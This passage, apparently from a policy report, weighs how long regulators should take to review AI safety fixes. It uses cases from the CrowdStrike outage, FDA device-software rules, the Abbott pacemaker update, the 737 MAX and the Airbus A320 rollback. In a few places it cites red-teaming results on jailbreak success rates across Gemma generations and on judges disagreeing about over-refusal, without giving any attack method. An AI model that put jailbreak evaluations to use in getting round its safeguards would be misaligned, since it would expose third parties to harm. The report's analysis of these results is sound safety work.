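CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then many machines had crashed and staff had to repair them by hand. An automated method followed on 22 July, and about 99% of installations of the affected type were back online by 29 July. In the formula, T runs until users have recovered, so it is closer to ten days than to 78 minutes.

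The CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million devices and caused an estimated $5.4 billion in losses, according to figures cited in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reported that airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 more, hospitals cancelled operations, and emergency call centres were disrupted.

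Outside review did not prevent this. CrowdStrike submits every new Windows version of the program to a Microsoft certification scheme, which tests it with the configuration files current at the time. The February code contained the mismatch, but no file that would trigger it existed yet. A government that approved an AI model but exempted later classifier changes from review could miss a fault in the same way.

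The case also shows that it is dangerous to judge L by the size of a change. CrowdStrike treated configuration files as low-risk because they contained data and no code. A faulty AI classifier could stop a whole service if every request has to pass through it, even though it can look just as harmless. But a chatbot company can restore the old classifier on its own servers without repairing millions of customers' computers.

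A rough calculation suggests how much review each file would have justified. Meyers (2024), the company's senior vice president, said in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that it had gone a decade without such an incident. If it released about 11 files a day throughout that decade, it released about 40,000 in total, and the loss from the one disaster averages about $135,000 per file. Holding a file back from all customers for a week would probably have cost more than that, since they included more than half of the thousand largest American companies. But installing each file on a few test machines first would have taken little time and would very probably have revealed the crash.

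CrowdStrike made roughly that change. It now tests every configuration file, then releases it to successively larger groups, starting with its own computers and pausing between groups to watch for problems. "We are now treating the content updates as code," Meyers said, as quoted in CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. Customers can also choose to receive the files later, but Meyers told Congress that those who do will lack the latest information about threats.

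Representative Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had already used this remedy, adopting gradual releases and automatic rollback after its faulty update crashed customers' computers in 2007. Gradual release lowers L because a bad fix reaches few people at first, and it often lowers T because staff are watching for trouble. Lowering either one reduces how much a long review could add.

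### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows h, p, s, L or T in advance. Beattie and colleagues faced the same problem and left each administrator to estimate the cost and likelihood of a break-in. The estimates may not need to be accurate, though. A 30-day review of the classifier would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least 75 times as much harm as the example assumes. The same review of the weights would stop being worthwhile if the harm it prevents were smaller than assumed by a factor of 2.5. A regulator could therefore be confident about the classifier with very poor data, but would need better evidence to decide about the weights.

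The flaw's severity can reverse either answer. If a jailbreak is helping attackers damage a power grid and h is 10,000, even the retrained weights should wait no more than 18 hours. If the jailbreak is trivial and h is 1, the classifier can wait 40 days. Effort spent rating the flaw will therefore often improve the decision more than effort spent predicting faults in the fix.

Severity is hard to measure. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of attacks on four generations of a Google model, reports that counting every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack overstated the number of harmful successes by a factor of two to three, because many of those answers contained nothing dangerous. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two automated judges agreed closely about over-refusal but often disagreed about harmful compliance. A reviewer may therefore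 have more reliable figures for the inconvenience a fix causes than for the harm it prevents, which could bias decisions towards delay.

The formula also uses averages. Legislators may reasonably accept more harm on average to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, but either a bad fix or an unfixed flaw could cause the catastrophe.

### When attackers move on

Another objection is that delay matters less because attackers soon find new jailbreaks, which makes any one fix less valuable. Suppose interest in a jailbreak halves every ten days even if nobody fixes it. The harm during a wait then stays below about 1,440 units, however long the review takes. Reviewing the weights prevents 7,500 units of harm, so it is worthwhile at any length. The classifier's break-even point barely changes, because interest hardly falls in the first ten hours.

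The same decay also makes slow review of small fixes look worse. A fix loses half its value in the first ten days and seven-eighths within 30, so a company that had to wait a month for each approval would mostly be protecting users against attacks no longer in use.

Some attackers will switch to another jailbreak on the day the fix ships. If half of the harm continues by other means, the fix prevents only 50 units a day, and the break-even points double to 0.8 and 150 days. The broader the fix, the fewer attackers can switch. The classifiers in Peng and colleagues' experiment also blocked most altered versions of the attacks they were trained on, so an attacker would have needed a different method, not just new wording.

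In the Gemma study, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation produced harmful content on another, which suggests that replacing a model disables most known attacks. But the replacement can have more weaknesses of its own. Attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 19% on Gemma 2, though three runs per model are too few to establish that difference firmly. A known jailbreak can keep working on the old model until the replacement arrives, possibly months later, unless the company fixes it first.

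## How medical device rules treat software fixes

For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to decide which changes to a medical device need its agreement first. Many devices now depend on software that needs fixes after sale. An unfixed flaw can injure patients, and so can a bad fix. The FDA therefore faces much the same trade-off as an AI regulator, and it has written detailed rules for handling it.

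Device makers use two main routes to market. For a moderate-risk device, the maker usually seeks clearance under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, needs premarket approval, which generally requires clinical evidence. A 510(k) submission is formally called a "premarket notification", but the maker can't sell the device until the FDA clears it.

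### When a software change needs a new clearance

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the maker of a device sold under a 510(k) must submit a new 510(k) before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or a major change in its intended use. The FDA's guidance on applying the regulation, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), covers changes that improve safety or effectiveness as well as those that reduce it. A maker that changes its software to mitigate a known risk, or in response to injuries, will probably need a new clearance, which slows the fix. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, leaves it unclear whether an improvement can count as a substantial modification.

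For other changes, the maker works through four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, it probably needs no new clearance.
2. Does it only restore the device to the specification the FDA last cleared? If so, it probably needs none either.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device didn't already control, or require a new or changed safeguard against such harm? If so, it probably needs clearance.
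4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? If so, it probably needs clearance.

Whether a fix needs clearance can depend more on where the fault came from than on how dangerous it is. Suppose an infusion pump's cleared specification caps the flow at 10 millilitres an hour, but a coding error lets the pump exceed the cap. Correcting the code restores the specification, so the maker can probably release the correction at once. If the specification never included a cap, adding one creates a new safeguard against serious harm and probably needs clearance, even though patients face the same overdose in both cases. Rolling back to the cleared version, the quickest kind of repair, would normally count as restoring the specification.

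The maker answers these questions itself, records its reasons and shows the records to FDA inspectors on request. If it decides not to submit a change, routine testing has to confirm that decision, and the maker must go through the questions again if a result is unexpected. Once it has judged a change significant, it must submit the change even if the test results are good. Where nobody can estimate how likely a software failure is to cause harm, the FDA advises makers to judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone.

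The FDA also guards against small losses adding up by having makers compare each new version with the last one it cleared, not the last one they shipped. Suppose the FDA cleared a heart monitor that detects 95% of dangerous rhythms, and the maker then ships four changes that each lower that rate by one percentage point. Each version is only one point worse than the one before, but the fourth detects 91%, and the maker has to decide whether the four-point loss is significant.

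When a release combines several changes, the maker assesses each one separately and then all of them together. If only one change needs clearance, the maker can ship the others immediately, provided they work without that change. Under a similar rule, an AI company could ship a safety fix that needed no review before a new feature planned for the same release was cleared, so the feature would not justify delaying the fix.

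The words "significantly" and "major" have caused disputes between the FDA and device makers for years. In 2011 the FDA tried to update its 1997 general guidance on device changes. Makers objected that the new version would greatly increase the number of submissions, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it by law, as the law firm Sidley (2017) recounts. The FDA finished its current guidance on software changes in 2017.

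### Changes to high-risk devices

A device with premarket approval (PMA) comes under stricter rules. Its maker must generally file a supplement and wait for approval before any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes several procedures, of which these matter most here:

| Procedure | What it covers | When the maker can make the change |
|---|---|---|
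| 180-day supplement | Significant changes to design, software or labelling | After the FDA approves it |
| Real-time supplement | Minor changes, including to software, which the FDA and the maker review together in a meeting | After the FDA approves it |
| Changes being effected | Certain labelling and manufacturing changes that make the device safer | Once the FDA confirms that the change qualifies |
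| 30-day notice | Changes to manufacturing methods | After 30 days, unless the FDA objects |
| Periodic report | Changes that don't affect safety or effectiveness | At once, reporting it afterwards |

The "changes being effected" provision in 21 CFR 814.39(d) appears to offer a fast route for safety fixes. The maker labels the supplement with that name, explains the reason for the change and gives the date it will take effect. Once the FDA has acknowledged that the change qualifies, the maker can go ahead while the review continues, but the change remains provisional until the review ends.

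The procedure doesn't cover software repairs, however. In guidance from 2008, the FDA calls it a narrow exception and rules out design changes. The agency treats every software change as a design change, even one the maker calls a patch or a tweak. A maker could use the procedure to add a warning to a manual or an extra cleaning step that removes radioactive contamination from a wire, but not to redesign a heart implant so that it stays more firmly in place. The maker can therefore warn patients about a dangerous design before the FDA finishes its review, but it can't correct the design until the review is done.

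One reason to treat a design change differently from a new warning is that a new design can fail in ways the old one didn't, while a warning leaves the device unchanged. But some repairs are easy to check, and for these the real-time supplement may be the better precedent. The FDA used it when a manufacturer changed a circuit to fix battery failures in the portable unit that drives a heart pump. The change was minor, the FDA had already accepted the test method, and judging the results required expertise only in electrical engineering. A retrained AI classifier could meet similar conditions if the regulator and the company had agreed on the tests beforehand.

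### Security patches

The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) gives makers much more freedom to patch security flaws. It recommends that they assess how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how severely it could harm a patient, from temporary discomfort to death. They then use both assessments to classify the risk to patients as "controlled" (acceptably low) or "uncontrolled". Patches for controlled risks count as routine, and the FDA typically doesn't need to review them before release. Exposure of medical records doesn't count as patient harm, so a patch that only protects privacy is normally routine too.

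In one of the FDA's examples, a device has an unused communication port that an intruder might exploit, but another feature stops anyone from loading software onto the device remotely, so the risk is controlled and closing the port counts as a routine patch. In a second example, nothing stops an intruder from loading unauthorised software, so the risk is uncontrolled. The maker closes the port in both cases, so the classification depends on the flaw and not on the work involved in the repair.

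For uncontrolled risks, the guidance sets periods of 30 and 60 days. These limit how long the maker takes, not how long the FDA takes. A maker must normally report the correction of such a flaw to the FDA under a separate regulation, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce that duty if the maker meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan for a repair.
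- Within 60 days, it fixes the flaw, tests the fix and distributes it.
- It takes part in an organisation through which companies share information about security threats.

A maker that learned of a flaw on 1 March would have until 31 March to warn its customers and until 30 April to distribute the fix. Meeting these dates exempts the maker only from reporting. It must still work out whether the fix needs a new 510(k) or a supplement, and if a supplement took the full 180 days, that would be three times the 60 days allowed for distributing the fix. But in another of the FDA's examples, the maker of a high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, distributes an emergency patch within 60 days. That could happen only if the patch needed no supplement or the FDA approved one unusually fast.

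The rules therefore give the clearest exemption to patches for the least serious flaws. The opposite would make more sense, because delay is most dangerous when a flaw is severe. The FDA reduces the problem by encouraging interim protections, which it calls compensating controls. In one example, a manufacturer tells hospitals to disconnect a device from their networks while it prepares a patch. This makes patients safer during the wait, but the hospitals lose the functions that depend on the connection.

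In 2022, Congress made patching a legal duty by adding Section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to new submissions for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Makers must provide patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable flaws, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could create uncontrolled risks. Their submissions must include plans for monitoring flaws and a timetable for releasing patches, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Review before sale therefore covers both the device and the maker's ability to repair it later.

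The current guidance on these submissions dates from 3 February 2026, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). It replaced a June 2025 version and is not binding, though Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises makers to check their practices against it. Some security changes may still need a premarket submission. RAPS quotes the FDA as listing changes to authentication or encryption, new ways of connecting, and changes to how the device receives updates. Authentication is how a device checks who is giving it commands, so fixing a vulnerability in that check could require review.

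### Predetermined change control plans

For devices that use AI, the FDA can authorise a change before the maker has developed it. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later ship the changes listed in it without a new submission for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) applies to devices on the 510(k) and premarket approval routes, and to new types of moderate-risk device that have no equivalent on the market.

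*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists the three parts of a plan. The first describes the changes, which must be specific, limited and verifiable. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

One of the FDA's examples is a patient monitor whose maker wants to retrain the AI model to reduce false alarms. The first part of its plan might allow up to two retrainings a year, with each new version installed in every hospital at once (the figures here are invented). The protocol would require training data from several hospitals and test data that the engineers never train on. It would allow release only if false alarms fell by at least 10% and the monitor detected at least as many real emergencies as before. It would also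 specify how the maker will tell users, watch the results and decide whether to roll back an update. The risk assessment would cover the risk that a quieter monitor misses emergencies in some groups of patients.

If the retrained model misses its targets, the maker can't release it just by explaining why. But according to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), an analysis of the previous version of the guidance, the maker may test again if it can resolve the failure, for example because the cause had nothing to do with the plan, and may release the change if it passes. A maker that departs from its plan without authorisation risks enforcement, including seizure of its devices.

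Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The maker of the monitor couldn't use the plan to add a prediction that the device had never made before. In another example from Brown and Szewczyk, the maker of a tool that examines skin lesions could extend it to more smartphones if their cameras met a minimum standard, but would need a new submission to add heat imaging or to offer the tool directly to patients. Most changes to the plan itself also need the FDA's agreement.

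A plan works well for safety fixes that the maker can foresee, such as retraining a model that raises too many alarms. It helps much less with unforeseen faults. If no listed change would fix the fault, the ordinary rules apply, and the maker may have to wait for clearance. Adding more changes to the plan only partly solves this, because the FDA recommends a limited number, as Baumhardt notes, and each one needs its own tests. The EU's exception for changes determined in advance has the same weakness.

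The FDA's authorisation letter names the device's update plan, and the device's public summary gives details, so outsiders can count the plans and see what each allows. That count would show how many makers may update their AI under a plan, but not how often they do, because these updates need no further submission. To learn how often fixes ship, someone would have to collect the version histories that makers give their users.

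### The pacemaker update of 2017

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm betting that St. Jude Medical's share price would fall, published a report on security flaws in the company's heart devices. St. Jude disputed the claims and sued for defamation, according to The Washington Times (2017). Abbott bought St. Jude in January 2017 and soon afterwards released a first software update, for patients' home monitors. On 23 August 2017, about a year after the report, the FDA approved new firmware (the software built into the device) for the pacemakers, and doctors could install it from 29 August.

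CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, which reprints the FDA's notice, explains that an attacker with commercially available equipment could have drained a pacemaker's battery or changed how it paced the heart. The flaws affected 465,000 devices implanted in the United States, though nobody had reported any harm from them. After the update, any equipment that tried to communicate with a pacemaker had to provide authorisation.

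The FDA's notice doesn't give the date the company submitted the firmware, so the year can't be used to measure review time. Even if the FDA had taken a full 180 days, review would account for only half the year. The dispute, the change of owner and the engineering would have taken up the rest, and outsiders can't work out how long each took.

After approval, each patient still had to visit a clinic, where a doctor held a wand over the implant for about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. The FDA and Abbott advised doctors to discuss the update at the patient's next regular visit, and Fox Business' *Abbott Releases New Software Updates to Protect Pacemakers From Hacking* reported that Abbott left the decision to the doctor's judgement. In a study cited in *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, only 25% of patients had the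 update at their next visit, so the others remained exposed well after the FDA approved it.

Doctors had some reason to hesitate, because the update could go wrong. The notice gave malfunction rates from the company's earlier firmware updates. Eight months later, Abbott's *Battery Performance Alert and Cybersecurity Firmware Updates* (2018), a letter to doctors, reported how the pacemaker update had gone. The last column below shows how many patients each rate would affect if all 465,000 had the update.

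| Outcome | Rate | Number in 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected: incomplete update, old firmware reloaded | 0.161% | 749 |
| Expected: loss of the pacemaker's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Expected: complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |
| Reported: incomplete update, device left in backup mode until technicians helped | 0.62% | 2,883 |
| Reported: discomfort while in backup mode | 0.14% | 651 |

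The rate of incomplete updates was almost four times the earlier figure, although the two may not measure exactly the same thing. Technical staff resolved every case, and Abbott received no reports of serious harm. The study of patients at their next visit also found no pacing failures.

A complete failure rate of 0.003% is about one device in 33,000. For a patient who considered a complete failure and a successful attack equally bad, the update was worth having only if an attack on their pacemaker was more likely than that. With no known attacks among 465,000 people, a doctor could reasonably have recommended the update or advised against it. A failed update was more dangerous for patients whose hearts depended entirely on the pacemaker, and the FDA suggested updating their devices where a temporary pacemaker was available.

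On this evidence, review before release was easy to justify. Waiting caused no known harm, while a serious fault in the firmware could have reached thousands of people before anyone understood it, and fixing it would have required another round of clinic visits. The judgement would have been different if someone had been attacking pacemakers in the meantime.

Implanted defibrillators did not get their update until April 2018, about 20 months after the Muddy Waters report. For some models, Abbott combined the security fix with an alert for batteries that ran down too early. The battery fault was arguably more urgent, since a flat battery could stop the device from delivering a life-saving shock, as *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* explains. The Abbott letter presents both as one upgrade, so a doctor who wanted the battery alert for a patient had to accept the security change too.

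### Does FDA review stop makers from patching?

The FDA's guidance classes most of what device makers do about security flaws as routine updates, which typically need no review before release. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* notes that the FDA has made this point repeatedly and that most makers are still slow to provide patches. This suggests that review is not the main obstacle, although many people believe that makers leave devices unpatched because every patch has to go through the FDA. The article is an opinion piece, and the passage gives no figures for the delay, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

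The St. Jude devices show several other causes. Two older families of defibrillator couldn't accept the new firmware. Their owners could have the radio link switched off permanently, but Abbott advised against it for most patients, who would have lost home monitoring, which appears to improve survival. Doctors and patients could decline the update, and many at least put it off. The company also made a clerical error in 2016, listing a small number of defibrillators under the wrong model numbers. As a result, its systems didn't check those devices for battery faults from August 2017 until it corrected the records the following spring.

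The belief is partly right about the most serious flaws, though. The pacemaker firmware needed the FDA's approval, and any patch that changes how a device checks commands may need it too. Two parts of the advice on 510(k) changes are also hard to reconcile. The first question exempts a change made only to strengthen security, but one of the general principles calls for a new clearance whenever a maker sets out to significantly reduce a known risk, whatever the answers to the questions. A patch for a security flaw that could kill a patient fits both descriptions. A cautious maker might submit it and wait, just as AI companies seem to have held back European releases while they worked out what data protection law required.

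An exemption from review therefore removes only one of the causes of delay. This is presumably why Congress added a duty to patch, and the slowest AI companies might need a similar duty.

### Why AI fixes are harder to judge

The FDA can tell whether an updated pacemaker is the same product, only safer, because the maker has stated what the device is for and the FDA has a cleared specification to compare it with. Tests can show whether the updated pacemaker still keeps a heart beating at the right rate. A general chatbot has no such stated use. People ask it for computer code, medical information and homework help, and a change that makes it safer for one purpose can make it worse for another.

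Few AI fixes would qualify for the FDA's exemption for pure security patches, because the FDA first asks whether a patch has any other effect on the product. A pacemaker checks authorisation separately from pacing the heart, so engineers can strengthen the check without changing the pacing. An AI classifier examines the same requests that users want the model to answer, so a fix to the classifier can also affect ordinary use. Anthropic's June repair to Fable 5 would have failed the FDA's first question because it caused more false alarms during ordinary coding.

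The exemption for restoring a device to its specification would be just as awkward to apply to AI models. If a model had no specification, no repair would qualify. A developer could write a specification under which its model must never help with a cyberattack, but then any repair to stop jailbreaks that get such help would qualify, even if it also blocked half of all legitimate security work. The FDA avoids this problem because a device's specification also covers its performance, such as how fast it responds or how reliably it detects a disease.

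Flaws in medical devices and chatbots also endanger different people. A vulnerable pacemaker endangers the patient, who can work with a doctor to weigh the flaw against the risk of the update. A jailbreak may harm strangers who have never used the chatbot, and the person using it usually wants the flaw to stay open, so it would make no sense to ask users to consent to each fix.

AI systems with a narrow purpose are much more like medical devices. For example, the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants can state what the tool should do, measure how well it does it, and test whether a fix that stops it from following instructions hidden in CVs has changed the ranking of honest applicants.

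## How aviation rules treat software fixes

Software helps fly airliners, and thousands of aircraft can carry the same version, so a bad change or an unfixed flaw could endanger a great many passengers. The main regulators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), control which software changes airlines may install. They can also order airlines to install a fix or to ground aircraft until they do.

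### Minor and major changes

The FAA approves each aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that wants to change the design, including its software, has to classify the change as minor or major. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* (14 CFR 21.93) defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and every other change as major.

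Section 21.95 lets a manufacturer approve a minor change by a method the FAA accepts and send in the data afterwards. For a major change, section 21.97 requires the manufacturer to supply the data, show that the change and everything it affects comply with the rules, and certify that it has done so. These sections set no deadline for the FAA's answer. An application to change a large airliner stays valid for five years, which suggests roughly how long the process can take.

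Safety fixes are not exempt, because a change that improves safety can also have an "appreciable effect." Even when the FAA has ordered a correction and found that it needs a design change, section 21.99 requires the manufacturer to submit the new design for approval before giving it to airlines.

To classify a software change, engineers carry out a change impact analysis. They list the requirements and code they have altered, trace which other functions use the same data, and check that the program still fits in memory and finishes its calculations on time. They also consider what pilots and mechanics would notice. The analysis shows which tests they must repeat. For example, if engineers change a flight control program to compare two sensors instead of reading one, the program must handle disagreements between them. This alters how the aircraft behaves, and pilots may need a new warning.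 That change is major even if it takes only a few lines of code, whereas correcting a misspelt message in a maintenance log would be minor.

### Testing according to the severity of failure

The amount of testing depends on what could happen if the software failed. DO-178C, an industry standard that both regulators accept, has five levels. Each level sets a number of objectives, such as reviewing the requirements or tracing each line of code to a requirement.

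| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Show that each condition can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Take every decision both ways |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, possibly injuries | 62 | Run every statement |
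| D | Minor: a slight reduction in safety | 26 | No set requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No set requirement |

A program might lower the plane's nose if a sensor reads too high and the autopilot is off. Level C would need one test, with both conditions true, to run that instruction. Level B would need a second test in which the program does not lower the nose. Level A would need three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the sensor condition false, and one with only the autopilot condition false. A small change at level A can take a long time to verify when there are dozens of conditions and much of the work is checked by engineers who didn't do it.

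### Approval by the manufacturer

Aviation regulators leave much of the work of classifying and checking design changes to the companies they regulate. According to the FAA, the holder of a type certificate decides whether its own change is major or minor. The FAA also authorises some employees of manufacturers to check compliance on its behalf. In Europe, a company with a design organisation approval can classify its own changes and approve many of them itself.

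Delegation saves time, but the people checking a design work for the company that wants to sell it. Congressional investigators examined the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months, and listed "conflicted representation" and Boeing's influence over FAA oversight among five main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In response, Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020 but did not end it. Manufacturers must now disclose certain safety-critical information to the FAA, including safety assessments of systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

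### Emergency airworthiness directives

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft already in service. It can require an inspection, a repair or a new procedure for pilots, and it can forbid flights until an airline has complied. American agencies normally invite public comment before making a rule, but the FAA can skip that step when delay would be dangerous. It did so on 28 November 2025, when it sent the order described in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) directly to airlines. The order bound each airline from the day the airline received it. The FAA published the order in January and took comments until 19 February, 12 weeks after issuing it.

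In a directive, the regulator tells airlines what to do but doesn't design the repair. If an approved repair already exists, airlines can start making it at once. If not, the regulator can order an interim measure, ground the aircraft, or let it fly unchanged while engineers work on a fix.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. It was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft dating from 1967, and its larger engines made it handle differently in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

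On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing had not classed such a failure as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a test by one of Boeing's own pilots in which a 10-second response led to a "catastrophic" result. The reliability of a scale like the one in DO-178C depends on how accurately people judge the severity of a failure.

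On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down. The directive didn't mention MCAS. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on software that would compare readings from both sensors, act only once for each high reading and leave pilots enough control to overcome it.

In December, the FAA estimated that without a software fix the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. That estimate covered thousands of aircraft over several decades, and fewer than 400 were then in service, so it was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft immediately than it may seem. If 15 crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft that each fly for 45 years, there would be one crash per 14,400 aircraft-years. At that rate, a fleet of 350 would have roughly one crash every 41 years, and the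 chance of a crash in the 132 days after the Lion Air accident would be about 0.9%.

Those numbers made it seem tolerable to keep flying until the fix was ready. But the 737 MAX had already crashed once in its first 17 months of service. One accident is weak evidence of a long-run rate, but it fits poorly with a rate of one crash in 41 years. In terms of the break-even formula, the FAA probably set the daily harm from the unfixed flaw far too low.

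Boeing submitted its proposed fix on 21 January 2019, and FAA staff tested it in a simulator and in flight. On 10 March, a false sensor reading again set off MCAS, this time on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The next day, the FAA said it expected to make the software changes mandatory no later than April. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after regulators in China and Europe had done so.

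A partial US government shutdown from 22 December to 25 January may have delayed the fix. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that the shutdown had stopped work for five weeks, which the FAA disputed. Only its last four days came after Boeing's submission, so it can't explain much of the delay in formal review. It could have slowed the earlier work if Boeing's engineers needed answers from FAA staff who were off work.

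The grounding lasted until 18 November 2020. The dates allow a rough division between engineering and approval:

| Period | Days | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air crash to Boeing's submission | 84 | Engineering |
| Submission to the Ethiopian Airlines crash | 48 | FAA testing, with Boeing still revising the software |
| Grounding to Boeing's announcement that the software was finished | 64 | Engineering |
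| Announcement to the end of the FAA's certification flights | 412 | Redesign, repeated tests and FAA checks |
| Certification flights to the end of the grounding | 140 | Approval, including 45 days of public comment |

Engineering took up nearly two-thirds of the time between the two crashes. Approval accounted for at most 48 days, and probably less, because Boeing had not finished the software. If the regulator had approved the fix instantly in January, airlines would still have had to install it, and it would have been incomplete, though it might have prevented the second crash. Grounding the aircraft in November would have prevented that crash.

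The 412 days are harder to divide. Boeing announced in May 2019 that it had finished the software, but in June FAA pilots using a simulator found that a failed microprocessor could also force the nose down, and that recovery took too long. Boeing had to redesign the system so that the aircraft's two flight control computers checked each other. Later work showed that some wiring ran too close together and could short-circuit. The FAA eventually required new software, rerouted wiring, a working alert for sensors that disagreed, new pilot procedures and simulator training.

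The long review found real dangers, but the MCAS fix had not created them. Installing the first version of the fix in January would have removed most of the risk from the known flaw while leaving the microprocessor and wiring problems in place. While an aircraft is still carrying passengers, there is a strong case for approving a sound partial fix and continuing to look for other faults. Once the FAA had grounded the fleet, it could look for those faults without exposing anyone to them.

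### The Airbus A320 family

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot corrected the drop after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigator. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the American investigators' preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

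Airbus traced the likely problem to software called L104 in the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Intense solar radiation could corrupt data the computer needed. In the worst case, the resulting movement might overstress the aircraft's structure.

L104 was itself a safety upgrade. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) had recommended it to reduce the risk of pilots losing control. L104 limited how far pilots could raise the nose when some automatic protections had failed, which would delay a stall, and it kept other protections working after certain faults. EASA says the update also introduced the weakness that was exposed on the JetBlue flight.

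On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus told airlines to return to the previous software, L103+. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) told mechanics to upload the old software or, on aircraft that couldn't accept an upload, to replace both computers with units that already contained it. Airbus estimated that the work would take three hours, and it approved the technical instructions itself, under its design organisation approval. This kind of delegation, which had weakened oversight of the 737 MAX, helped get the repair out quickly.

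EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) made the change compulsory the same day, without the usual consultation. It took effect just before midnight UTC on Saturday. After that, an affected aircraft could not fly until mechanics had repaired it, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where they could do the repair. The FAA issued a matching order on the Friday.

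Wizz Air said it had updated all its affected A320s overnight, according to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* Airbus (2025) said that by Monday fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed work, which means more than 98% were ready within three days. Some took longer, and the Colombian airline Avianca stopped taking bookings for dates until 8 December.

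The figure of 6,000 aircraft may include some that turned out to need no repair. The FAA's order covered 2,007 American aircraft, but the agency estimated that only about 550 (27%) might need work. AeroMorning, by contrast, describes the 6,000 as well over half of the active fleet worldwide. The FAA estimated labour at $255 per aircraft and had no reliable figure for parts.

Airlines could act this quickly because L103+ already had approval and mechanics knew how to install it. Nobody had to establish exactly why L104 had failed. Six months later, the investigation was still open and the cause was still a guess, according to *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026). Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that a new function in L104 was not cross-checked by another computer and had too little protection against corrupted data. If so, the flaw reached thousands of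 aircraft despite one of the strictest software standards in any industry.

The rollback also removed the protections L104 had added. By February 2026, the upgrade had disappeared from Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2026), and Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reported that 20% of the A320 fleet had the new pitch limit. In July, a replacement directive, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), still barred L104 from the affected aircraft but allowed later versions of the computer as well as L103+. It went through ordinary consultation and took 83 days from draft to publication, while the emergency directive took less than a day from Airbus' alert.

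### How far this applies to AI models

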